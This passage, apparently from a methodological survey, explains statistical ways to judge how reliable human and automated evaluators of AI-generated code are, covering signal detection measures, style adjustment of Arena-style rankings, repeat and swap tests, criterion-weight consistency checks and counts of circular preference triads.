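Public voting sites have simpler safeguards. In an analysis of its released data, Arena (2025) counted only one vote per session, because a session usually comes from one person pursuing one topic. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes cast in a chat application that allows each verified person only one account. People who made fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95.3% of the votes, so no one person dominates the ranking, but votes by the same person are still correlated.

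### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to approve

A controlled edit can show that comments or explanations change people's verdicts, but researchers need an oracle to show whether the verdicts get worse. They first label each program right or wrong using a thorough test suite, which serves as the oracle. Evaluators then accept or reject the programs without seeing the labels. The results give H, the share of right programs that evaluators accept, and F, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs they accept.

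Signal detection theory uses these rates to separate two things that a single accuracy score mixes. It assumes that each program gives the evaluator an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the evaluator approves when this impression is strong enough. Right programs make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

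d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first quantity, d′, measures how well evaluators tell right programs from wrong ones, and is 0 if they cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is the criterion, which is 0 if evaluators make both kinds of error equally often and negative if they lean towards approval.

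Suppose researchers randomly attach either a short or a long explanation to the same set of programs. The first two rows show an invented result. The third shows what might happen if the long explanation helped people find bugs.

| Explanation | Right programs approved | Wrong programs approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Long | 84% | 48% | 1.04 | −0.47 |
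| Long and helpful | 84% | 20% | 1.84 | −0.08 |

In the second row, the long explanation raises approval of both correct and incorrect programs. Evaluators distinguish them about as well as before, but their threshold for approval is lower.

Measuring only accuracy could hide this or even make it look like an improvement. If half the programs are correct, accuracy falls only from 70% to 68%. If 80% are correct, it rises from 70% to 78%, because people who approve more readily make fewer errors when most programs are correct.

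In the experiment by Kaufman and Murali, participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. The same formulas give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about −0.3, so participants were only weakly able to tell the assertions apart and leaned towards approval. This calculation pools all the participants, which tends to understate the typical person's d′ if some are much stricter than others.

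### When the two measures mislead

The criterion, c, can fall even when evaluators have not become more lenient. Suppose evaluators still approve 70% of a new model's correct programs, but approve 48% of its incorrect ones instead of 30% because those look better. Then d′ falls to 0.57 and c falls to −0.24, although the evaluators may require the same strength of impression as before. The value of c falls because the formula measures the criterion from the midpoint between correct and incorrect programs, and that midpoint has moved.

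This matters for results like those of Wen and colleagues, who compared programs from before and after training. To attribute a change in c to the evaluators, researchers need to keep the programs the same and change only a surface feature, which they can do by combining an oracle with a controlled edit.

Showing that d′ stayed the same also takes more data than showing that c moved. Suppose each of the first two rows in the table came from 100 independent verdicts on right programs and 100 on wrong ones. The change in c would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence. But the change in d′ would have a margin of error of about 0.5, so evaluators could have lost half their ability to tell right programs from wrong ones without the experiment detecting it.

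Mistakes by the oracle add to the uncertainty. If one in ten programs labelled wrong is actually right, evaluators who approve 70% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones will appear to have a false positive rate of 34%, and their measured d′ will fall from 1.05 to 0.94.

Researchers can avoid some labelling errors by planting the mistakes themselves. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created deliberately flawed text answers for crowd workers, experts and language models to judge. A planted bug gives a more certain label than a failed test, but it may be easier or harder to find than the bugs models write on their own.

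### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Most votes on public sites come with neither an edited twin nor an oracle. Style adjustment tries to extract the effect of style from these votes by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

logit P(A beats B) = b_A − b_B + g(z_A − z_B)

Here z is a measured feature of each answer, such as its length, and g is how strongly voters appear to favour that feature. The analyst records z for every answer, then finds the model strengths and the value of g that best explain the votes. Each feature gets its own g. The strengths give a ranking of the models for answers of equal length and formatting.

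LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method to the group's own Chatbot Arena. The features were an answer's length in tokens and its number of headers, bold phrases and lists. LMSYS divided the difference in length between two answers by the sum of their lengths, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, but answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. It then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable.

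| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. If one unit on the rescaled measure is a standard deviation, as is common, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of votes between equally strong models.

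The coefficient for lists more than triples when length is left out of the model. Long answers probably contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then includes part of the effect of length. The coefficient for length can include the effect of quality in the same way, because the model has no term for an answer's quality on a particular question.

The adjustment changed the rankings considerably. The ranks below allow ties.

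| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS did not publish a separate coding table with these results. The hard prompts are the closest substitute, but they cover many subjects, so readers cannot treat the changes as changes in a coding ranking.

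In Scale AI's data, an answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Unlike LMSYS, Scale AI adjusted for the plain difference in tokens, so the two adjustments would treat the same pair of answers differently. Only 12.4% of Scale AI's prompts were about coding.

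### Present use on Arena

Chatbot Arena is now part of Arena, which still describes style control in its *FAQ* as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. In a public dataset of its past rankings, Arena provides the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It provides WebDev, its ranking for building websites, only without style control. The dataset labels results by category, so readers may be able to compare the text ranking's coding results with and without style control, but Arena does not report this comparison in its announcement.

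According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for search in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat.

In May 2026, Arena extended the same technique to the conditions under which people vote. It had begun turning some conversations with a single model into comparisons between two, and voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect to its text, vision, search and document rankings.

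Adjusting for position is relatively safe if the software assigns sides at random, because the side is then unrelated to quality. But a model from the same organisation as the earlier replies might continue the conversation better, so adjusting for a shared organisation could remove a deserved advantage.

Small changes in the formula can reorder the top of a ranking. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed the two leading models for software and IT questions one point apart. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the leader would win 50.1% of votes between them. The 2024 coefficient for length corresponds to about 43 points per unit, so even a much weaker length effect could decide which of two similarly close models comes first.

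### When longer code is better code

The main objection to style adjustment is that it can penalise a program for a feature that makes it better. Code that checks for an empty list is longer than code that crashes on one, and voters may choose it because it works.

Suppose a site ranks three models, P, Q and R, whose programs differ only in whether they handle empty lists. All of R's programs do, while P and Q each handle them in a random half of their programs. The code for this adds one unit of length. Evaluators run every program and care only about whether it works. They choose a program that handles empty lists over one that doesn't 73% of the time, and split evenly when both programs handle them or neither does.

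When R faces P, there are two equally common cases:

- P's program also handles empty lists. The lengths are equal, and R wins 50% of the time.
- P's program does not handle them. R's program is one unit longer, and R wins 73% of the time.

R therefore wins about 62% of its votes against each of P and Q, and the plain Bradley–Terry model correctly ranks it first. But once the model includes length, it can fit every vote perfectly with g = 1 and equal strengths for P, Q and R. The adjusted ranking is then a three-way tie, which gives R no credit for writing the most reliable code.

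Now suppose that the evaluators never run the programs and simply prefer longer ones. Their votes could be exactly the same, and so could the adjusted ranking. Here the tie is fair, because R won only through the voters' preference for length. Collecting more votes of this kind, however many, would not show which explanation is correct.

LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Scale AI's adjustment for loading time may have the same problem. Voters tended to favour slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that they associate waiting with careful thought. But the models with extended thinking were slower and also did better on difficult prompts, so voters may have been rewarding better answers. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second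 place to seventh.

Tone can also be part of what the user asked for. Arena later extended its adjustment to emojis and emotional tone, which lowered the rank of Grok-3 and raised that of Claude 3.7. In the same votes, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Adjusting for tone as if it were unrelated to quality would discount votes that such answers won by doing what the user asked.

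### How far the reply succeeds

A defender of style adjustment can reply that the adjusted ranking has a different purpose from the plain one. It estimates which model would win if the answers had the same length and formatting, and readers can compare the two rankings. If a model is at the top of both, its position is probably not due to the measured features. If a model drops sharply in the adjusted ranking, someone should read its answers to find out what the extra length contains.

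The adjustment also reduces how much a developer gains in the ranking by training a model to add 300 useless words. But it may reduce the gain from training a model to handle more edge cases too, so it works as a defence against padding only if most of the extra length is padding.

A better reply is to measure quality and include it. For code with an oracle, the analyst can add a term for test results:

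logit P(A beats B) = b_A − b_B + g(z_A − z_B) + h(t_A − t_B)

Here t is the share of tests that each program passes, and g now reflects how voters choose between programs with similar test results. In the invented example, this would work only if some long programs failed to handle empty lists or some short ones handled them. Otherwise length and correctness would always change together, and the computer could not separate g from h. Tests also don't measure qualities such as maintainability, so if voters preferred longer programs because they were easier to change, this would still look like a bias towards length.

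A controlled edit can settle the question in the example. The researchers add one unit of useless code to each of P's programs and confirm that its behaviour is unchanged. If evaluators care only about whether programs work, the padded and original versions will each win half the votes. If evaluators simply prefer longer programs, the padded version will win 73%. The regression gives g = 1 in both cases because nobody varied length independently of quality.

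The same limit applies to other regressions on people's ordinary choices, including the one that Mittal and colleagues fitted to developers' choices. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality in text, but they likewise could not tell whether assertive answers seemed better or better answers seemed more assertive. When hidden instructions made the answers more assertive, the quality ratings rose only slightly.

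A controlled edit measures the effect of only one particular change. An experiment that pads programs with useless lines would not show how people react to programs that are longer because of comments, repeated code or descriptive names. Readers annoyed by useless lines may welcome useful ones. A regression covers all the ways length varies in real answers but mixes them together, so it is a good way to find features worth testing in an experiment. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but Arena's later analysis of tone still relied on ordinary votes.

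An analyst could also take the size of the bias from an experiment instead of estimating g from the votes. Suppose a controlled edit shows that the commented version wins 56% of correctness judgements between otherwise identical programs, which is a logit of 0.24. Suppose also that one model's commented programs beat another model's uncommented ones 60% of the time, a logit of 0.41. Subtracting the effect of the comments leaves about 0.16, so the first model would be expected to win 54% of the time without them. This assumes that comments help every program by the same amount on the logit scale. The effect of screen position in Copilot Arena was not constant, so the analyst would need to repeat the edit on programs of different quality before relying on a single correction.

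## Contradictions within one evaluator's answers

If two of an evaluator's answers break a rule that sound judgements should satisfy, at least one of them is unreliable. Researchers can check for this without knowing which program is better. They need only a second answer from the same person, or a record of how that person reached the first. The check does not show which answer is wrong.

### Showing the same item again

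In a repeat test, an evaluator sees the same program or pair again later, mixed in with other work, and a different answer triggers a flag. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse this test for people who choose between two answers from a language model. They assume that an evaluator pays attention to a share η of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Attentive people can also change their minds, so δ is the chance that an attentive evaluator's second answer is no better than a guess at the first. The chance of a match is then

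P(same answer twice) = ½ + ½ η(1 − δ)

Someone who always flips a coin has η = 0 and matches half the time. A match rate between 50% and 100% is harder to interpret. In the invented median task, the careful evaluator picks the better program 90% of the time and so gives matching answers 82% of the time. The formula gives the same 82% for someone who is always attentive but often changes their mind (η = 1, δ = 0.36) and for someone who flips a coin on 36% of the pairs and has fixed opinions on the rest (η = 0.64, δ = 0).

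The usual alternative to repeating questions is to have an expert recheck some of the answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 answers per person to identify inattentive evaluators reliably. Most pairs in those datasets were close calls, on which two careful people can easily disagree. Repeated questions avoid this problem because they compare each evaluator's answers only with that same person's other answers.

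However, that advantage depends on δ being small, and people probably change their minds most often on close calls. If a group splits evenly over a pair, half may firmly prefer one program and half the other, and repeats will work well. But everyone may be undecided, and then even attentive evaluators will often fail the repeats.

Evaluators may contradict themselves because they are undecided, which is not a fault. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review decades of research in which people formed opinions only when asked, from whatever considerations came to mind. They accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference, though that person's two answers would still differ in 37.5% of repeat tests. People may also change their answers because they have no opinion, or because they have learned something since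 the first showing. For example, an evaluator who realises halfway through that empty lists matter should judge some programs differently from then on.

### Regrading student programs

The closest measurement for code comes from grading student assignments. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), Messer, Brown and colleagues had 28 experienced student programmers each grade 40 Java projects from a first-year course. The graders gave separate letter grades, from A++ to F, for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation. They graded the projects in two batches of 20, with a two-week break between them, and one project from the first batch reappeared in the second under a new number.

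Six graders noticed the repeat. Of the other 22, only one gave the same four grades both times. The average change was 1.79 steps for correctness, 1.57 for documentation, 1.36 for readability and 1.25 for elegance, where one step is the difference between A and A−. These averages appear to include the six who noticed, so memory may have reduced them.

The one-in-22 figure makes graders look less consistent than they were, because it includes only those who repeated all four grades. If each grade had an independent 50% chance of staying the same, only 6% of graders, or about 1.4 out of 22, would repeat all four.

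The size of the changes is more worrying. About 90% of all grades were among the top seven, B− or higher. Two grades drawn at random from those seven would differ by about 2.3 steps on average, not much more than the 1.79 steps by which correctness grades changed. This comparison is rough because graders did not use the seven grades equally often.

Grades for correctness changed most, although correctness should be the most objective of the four. Messer and colleagues suggest that inexperience may be the cause, since 21 of the 28 graders had never graded before and had to learn what this assignment required. Some changes may therefore be corrections. The averages ignore whether a grade rose or fell, so they do not show whether graders became stricter.

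Graders were largely unaware of their inconsistency. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently. Twenty had gone back over their grades, many of them only briefly. Each grader had only one repeated project, which is too little evidence to identify which individuals were unreliable.

### Memory and the gap between showings

Evaluators who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If a share m of them do this and the rest match their first answer at a rate a, the observed rate is m + (1 − m)a. In the grading experiment, six of 28 participants noticed the repeated project. If the same share repeated their answers from memory and the true rate were 70%, the observed rate would be 76%. Noticing can also have the opposite effect. One of the six took the repeated project for plagiarism and changed both grades to F.

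Messer and colleagues tried to disguise the repeat by telling graders that the collection might contain duplicates because students had worked in groups, and by choosing projects of ordinary size and theme. A fifth of the graders still noticed after two weeks.

A longer gap between two rounds of scoring weakens graders' memory of the first round but leaves more time for their standards to change. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), graders scored the same student answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.82, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily. The 95% intervals for the four undergraduates ran from 0.46–0.68 for the least consistent to 0.67–0.82 for the most consistent. People can score fairly consistently after more than two months, at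 least on statistics answers.

The right gap between an item and its repeat depends on how memorable the item is. An evaluator may remember an unusual game for months but forget one of fifty similar sorting functions within the hour. Researchers can ask evaluators afterwards whether they noticed any repeats, and report the results with and without those who did. They can also repeat some items soon and others much later. If answers match less often after the longer gap, that would suggest that evaluators were remembering their earlier answers after the shorter one, although changing standards could also cause the drop.

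Neither experiment used AI-generated code, for which no published repeat rate seems to be available.

### Reversing the order or the question

In a swap test, an evaluator compares the same two programs twice, with the order reversed the second time, and fails by choosing the same position both times. In a related test, the order stays the same but the second question is which program is worse, and the evaluator fails by naming the same program as both better and worse. The table gives the chance that each evaluator from the median task fails a single test, if they don't remember their first answer.

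| Evaluator | Same order | Order reversed | Same order, "which is worse?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (right nine times in ten) | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always prefers the longest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the first on screen | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Twenty swap tests can distinguish fairly well between a careful evaluator and one who answers at random, though a single failure cannot. Flagging anyone who fails seven or more of the 20 tests identifies 94% of those who answer at random but wrongly flags 5% of careful evaluators.

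The failure rate is a poor measure of mild position bias. Suppose an evaluator picks program A with probability p = 70% when it is on top and q = 50% when it is at the bottom. If the two answers are independent, swapping the order raises the failure rate above that of same-order repeats by only (p − q)². In this example, the failure rate is 50% when the order is swapped and 46% for same-order repeats, so a bias of 20 percentage points adds only four points.

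The direction of the failures is more informative. This evaluator picks the top program both times in p(1 − q) = 35% of tests and the bottom program both times in q(1 − p) = 15%. The difference, p − q, is the full 20 points. A report on a swap test should therefore give the number of failures in each direction as well as the total.

Swap failures can also have innocent causes. Evaluators may choose differently each time if the two programs are close in quality, and reading the better program first may make it easier to spot what the other lacks. When the question is reversed, people may overlook the word "worse". A fast but unreadable program can be the better of the two for speed and the worse for readability.

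Researchers can test the effects of delay and order together by having people rate the same pair again later, with the order reversed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of texts on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again this way much later. The ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, so neither the delay nor the order can have mattered much. If the changes had been large, the test could not have shown which was responsible. The study also included pairs of identical texts. With code, an evaluator who strongly prefers one of two identical programs has probably either not read them or chosen by position.

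### The same checks on automated judges

The formal versions of these checks come from work on automated judges. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines commutativity as the share of pairs on which a judge makes the same choice in both orders, and negation invariance as the share on which it reverses its choice when the question is reversed. Both range from 0 to 1, but a judge choosing at random would score about 0.5. The paper also defines a measure for preference loops among three or more options.

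Ten language models judged which of two summaries was more coherent, and kept their choice on 53% to 78% of pairs when the order was swapped. These rates are out of date and do not apply to people. The test is also easier to run on a model, which can judge the second order without remembering the first, whereas a person needs a gap between the two.

In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) applied the swap test to individual criteria. They used pairs of programs that people had voted on in BigCodeArena. An automated judge proposed criteria for each pair and decided which program was better on each criterion, with the programs shown first in one order and then in the other. In the original order, 44.4% of its verdicts favoured the first program and 31.5% the second. After the researchers discarded every verdict that changed with the order, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%.

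The paper reports that 25,464 verdicts were discarded, about 34% of the total. But the number of verdicts fell from 75,177 to 55,511, a drop of 19,666, or 26%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The filter removes any verdict that follows position, so it would leave a similar split even if the judge were consistently wrong about the code. The near-even split after filtering therefore does not show that the remaining verdicts are right. Predicting human votes is a better test, and the filter raised the share of correct predictions from 63.6% to 64.6%.

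### Ratings against choices

Evaluators can rate programs one at a time or choose between two. If an evaluator rates program A above program B but chooses B in a direct comparison, the ratings contradict the choice. An evaluator who gives both programs the same rating can still choose one without contradiction, because a seven-point scale cannot record small differences.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate single answers from 1 to 7 and to compare pairs of answers, with "equal" as an option. The answers responded to general instructions rather than coding tasks. The two formats gave different results in 59.4% of 500 comparisons, mostly because only one of them gave a tie. They favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of the 500.

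Even 14.2% may not be a rate of self-contradiction. In one example, the paper mentions "the annotators responsible for rankings", which suggests that different people may have given the ratings and the choices.

The paper's figures on agreement between people also suggest that the format may matter less than the 59.4% implies. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called the pair equal, and agreement was 62.7%. Under the same scoring, agreement between ratings and choices was about 63%. Switching formats therefore produced about as much disagreement as asking another person the same question.

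The format can still matter in individual cases. In the example, people who compared the two answers preferred the denser one, while those who rated them separately marked it down for its density. With code, an evaluator who gave Program A a 6 and Program B a 5 might then see them side by side, notice that only B checks for an empty list, and correct the earlier ratings by choosing B.

To measure self-contradiction, researchers would need each evaluator to judge the same programs in both formats, with a gap between the two and the order randomised. They should also show some programs twice in the same format to measure how often evaluators change their answers anyway. Only conflicts beyond that rate would be due to the format.

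### Criterion ratings against the overall choice

On many evaluation forms, evaluators score two pieces of code, A and B, on separate criteria such as correctness and readability, then choose one overall. If an evaluator scores A at least as high as B on every criterion and higher on at least one, but chooses B overall, the answers are flagged as a possible contradiction.

The choice is a contradiction only if the list of criteria is complete. An evaluator may choose B because it is more secure when the form never asks about security. Coarse scores can also hide a reason, as when two programs both get 4 out of 5 for correctness although the evaluator considers one slightly safer. The check also works only if a higher score always makes a program more attractive. This would not hold for a criterion such as "amount of detail in comments", where an evaluator may want more only up to a point.

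The check can also miss real inconsistencies, because a general impression can influence the scores on individual criteria, as Hosking and colleagues found in evaluations of text. An evaluator who likes B's appearance may also give it higher scores for correctness and efficiency, and the answers will then agree. Scoring the criteria before making the overall choice may help, but evaluators can form an impression as soon as they see the code.

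BigCodeArena's optional votes on criteria could show how often evaluators contradict themselves when judging AI-generated code, but there seems to be no published rate. *CriterAlign* offers indirect evidence that a list of criteria can account poorly for people's choices. When the automated judge scored each program separately, the weighted totals predicted the human vote in at most 55.0% of pairs, compared with 60.4% when the same judge simply picked a winner.

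Prediction accuracy rose to 61.8% when the judge compared the two programs directly on each criterion and then weighed the verdicts. The full method, which also used guidance drawn from other human votes, reached 66.3%. In the remaining third of cases, the judge may have misjudged the programs, or its criteria may have left out something that mattered to the voters, so these errors do not show that the voters contradicted themselves.

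### Whether any weights fit all the choices

If each of two programs is better on some criterion, an evaluator can reasonably choose either. In Messer and colleagues' experiment, one student project completed the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. Two graders treated this as a serious fault and gave D and C− for correctness. The other two put more weight on what worked and gave B+ and A+. None of the four contradicted themselves by weighing the fault differently from the others.

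A single evaluator can still handle such trade-offs inconsistently. Suppose an evaluator always picks the program with the higher weighted total, where w₁ is the weight of correctness and w₂ the weight of readability. The weights can take any values except negative ones, and at least one must be positive. The evaluator then makes two choices:

- A is two points more correct than B, but B is one point more readable. The evaluator picks A, which implies 2w₁ > w₂.
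- D is three points more correct than C, but C is one point more readable. The evaluator picks C, which implies w₂ > 3w₁.

The evaluator gave up one point of readability to gain two points of correctness, but then refused to give up one point of readability to gain three. Each choice is reasonable alone, but together they imply 2w₁ > 3w₁, where w₁ is the weight on correctness. This is impossible unless w₁ is negative.

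The same test works for any number of criteria and choices. For each choice, an analyst subtracts the rejected program's scores from the chosen program's to get differences x₁, x₂ and so on. A computer then searches for non-negative weights that satisfy

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > 0

for every choice at once. This is a standard problem in linear programming. The analyst should first remove pairs with equal scores on every criterion, because no weights can explain a preference between them.

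The search fails exactly when the differences for some of the choices, possibly counted more than once, add up to zero or less on every criterion. In the example, the differences (2, −1) and (−3, 1) add up to (−1, 0), so the chosen programs are in total less correct than the rejected ones and no more readable. The simpler criterion check tests whether any single choice has this property.

With two criteria, an evaluator who answers by coin flip will probably fail the test after a few trade-offs. Each trade-off divides the possible ratios of w₁ to w₂ into those that favour one program and those that favour the other. If n trade-offs divide them at different points, there are n + 1 ranges, so only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible sets of answers fit any weights. The coin-flipper passes 75% of the time with two trade-offs, 19% with five and 1% with ten. An evaluator who always picks the more readable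 program passes every time, because w₁ = 0 fits those answers.

Adding criteria weakens the test. With ten criteria and ten choices, some set of weights will usually fit any answers if negative weights are allowed, so the test can flag answers only because it bans negative weights.

A sensible evaluator can fail for several reasons:

- **The importance of a criterion can depend on the task.** Correctness matters more in payment software than in a script that someone will run once.
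- **Points may not be equally valuable.** A rise in correctness from 1 to 3 can turn a useless program into a usable one, while a rise from 2 to 5 may bring less benefit. If A and B scored 3 and 1 for correctness and D and C scored 5 and 2, the two choices in the example could both be reasonable.
- **One slip can be enough.** In a long series of choices, a single mistaken click can rule out every set of weights.

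An analyst can measure how contradictory an evaluator's choices are by counting the fewest that must be dropped before one set of weights fits the rest. This count is more informative than a pass or fail result, but it needs a baseline, such as the count for a simulated evaluator who applies fixed weights with occasional errors.

### Verdicts against written reasons

An evaluator's explanation should support their verdict. To check this, a second person reads the explanation without seeing the verdict and guesses which program the evaluator chose. If the guess is wrong, the evaluator's answer is flagged.

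A grader in Messer and colleagues' study gave a project D− for correctness and wrote that it did not cover any of the requirements. The same grader gave an F to another project that also failed to meet them. Under the course's rubric, a D means that some tasks are incomplete, so the first comment fits an F better. But D− and F are adjacent grades, and the grader may have seen some merit that the comment left out.

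*CriterAlign* includes a clearer example, in which an automated judge compared two programs on whether the user could change settings while the program ran. Neither program fully allowed this, but the judge still gave one the advantage.

When a second reader flags explanations that seem to contradict their verdicts, many of the flags will be false alarms. Evaluators often describe the faults of the program they chose, because someone will have to fix them. Suppose 2% of explanations really contradict their verdicts and the second reader interprets 90% of explanations correctly. The reader would then flag about 12% of all verdicts, and only 16% of those flags would be real contradictions. If a third reader, equally accurate and with independent errors, must also flag the verdict, the share rises to 62%.

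The check also misses evaluators who choose first and invent a matching reason afterwards. Someone who always picks the program shown at the top can usually find something good to say about it. Asking for reasons also doesn't necessarily make verdicts more consistent. When Liu, Guo and colleagues had automated judges reason before answering, consistency did not generally improve and sometimes fell. They suggest that the judges may have applied different standards in different comparisons. This result may not apply to people.

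### Verdicts against the evaluator's own tests

If evaluators can run the code, a platform can record their inputs, the outputs and the final verdict. An evaluator who sees a program fail a valid test and still calls it correct has contradicted their own evidence. When evaluators compare two programs for correctness, the platform can flag anyone who runs the same tests on both and picks the one that failed more of them, although one serious failure can reasonably outweigh several trivial ones.

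The check works in only one direction, because an evaluator who rejects a program after it passes every test may have found an error by reading the code. A verdict on overall quality is harder to flag as a contradiction, because an evaluator may prefer a well-organised program with a small bug that they know how to fix.

Someone has to check that the test was valid before treating a flag as a contradiction. The evaluator may have expected the wrong output, noticed the mistake and rightly ignored the failure. The input may also fall outside the task. In the median example, Program B crashes on an empty list, but an evaluator can still accept it if the task promises at least one number. If a platform lets people edit the code, as BigCodeArena does, the record must also show which version failed.

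As with the other checks on code, there seem to be no published rates for people. Even a low rate would not be reassuring, because evaluators' own tests can be too weak to reveal errors, as they were in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

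## Loops in preferences and how to test for them

An evaluator who compares three or more programs in pairs can contradict themselves without seeing any pair twice. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three choices. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) recommends looking for such loops instead of repeating questions, because this needs no second round of judgements, by which time evaluators' standards may have changed. But loops also come from ordinary mistakes and from some reasonable ways of choosing.

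### Counting circular triads

In 1940, the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count loops from the number of comparisons each option wins. Suppose an evaluator compares every pair among n programs, without ties, and program i wins a_i times. The number of circular triads is

d = C(n,3) − [C(a₁,2) + C(a₂,2) + … + C(a_n,2)]

Here C(n,3) is the number of ways to choose three programs out of n, and C(a,2) is the number of ways to choose two out of a. If three programs do not form a loop, exactly one of them beats the other two. The bracket is the number of these triads, and the rest are loops.

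For example, suppose programs A to E win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Five programs form 10 triads. In 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 of these, one program beats both others. The remaining two are loops, so d = 2.

The coefficient of consistency, ζ, compares this count with the largest possible one:

ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − n) if n is odd

ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − 4n) if n is even

ζ is 1 when there are no loops and 0 when there are as many as possible. Five programs allow at most five loops, so two loops give ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

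A coefficient of consistency means little unless it is compared with the average for random answers. Comparing three programs in pairs has eight possible sets of answers, two of which are loops, so an evaluator who flips a coin turns a quarter of all triads into loops on average. With five programs, that is an average of 2.5 loops, and about 47% of coin-flippers make two or fewer, so two or fewer loops is weak evidence of consistent preferences. The average coefficient for coin-flippers also depends on the number of programs, and is 0.75 for three, 0.5 for five and 0.375 for seven. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels on maps, calculated the coefficient separately for each participant, using software that also gives the number of loops expected from random choices.

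A single answer can cause several loops. In the example, suppose A beats every other program, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. This creates two three-program loops, B–C–E and B–D–E, and both depend on the choice of E over B. If the evaluator had chosen B, the answers would give the ranking A, B, C, D, E.

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith justified counting triads only by simplicity and convenience. Slater proposed instead counting the fewest answers that would have to change to remove every loop, which is one in this case.

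The two measures treat mistakes differently. If an evaluator reverses one answer in a coherent ranking, the two programs compared form a loop with each program ranked between them, so the triad count penalises mistakes more when the two programs are further apart. Neither measure detects when an evaluator swaps two neighbouring programs, because the result is another coherent ranking.

### How many programs a test needs

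Coin-flippers sometimes avoid loops by luck. For n programs, there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of answers, of which n! are loop-free, one for each possible ranking. The chance of avoiding loops is therefore n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). The table compares coin-flippers with the careful evaluator from the median task, who picks the better program nine times in ten.

| Programs | Comparisons | Coin-flipper makes no loop | Careful evaluator makes no loop | Average loops, coin-flipper | Average loops, careful evaluator |
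|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 91% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% | 55% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.24% | 22% | 8.75 | 3.15 |

We can learn almost nothing about an individual from a test with three programs. Even with five, an absence of loops is not significant evidence against coin-flipping at the usual 5% level. The test needs at least six programs, because only 2.2% of people choosing by coin flip would avoid loops with that many.

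With seven programs, a rule that allowed no loops would catch nearly every coin-flipper, but it would also fail 78% of careful evaluators. A limit of three loops is more sensible, because only 3.3% of coin-flippers would pass. Careful evaluators average slightly more than three loops, however, so this limit would still fail many of them. The test also takes about two hours and 44 minutes, because it requires 21 comparisons, at CodePrefBench's average of 7.8 minutes per judgement.

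Counting loops also misses the evaluator from the median task who always picks the longest program. The evaluator who always picks the first program on screen makes as many loops as someone choosing by coin flip if the order is random, but none if the software always presents the programs in the same order.

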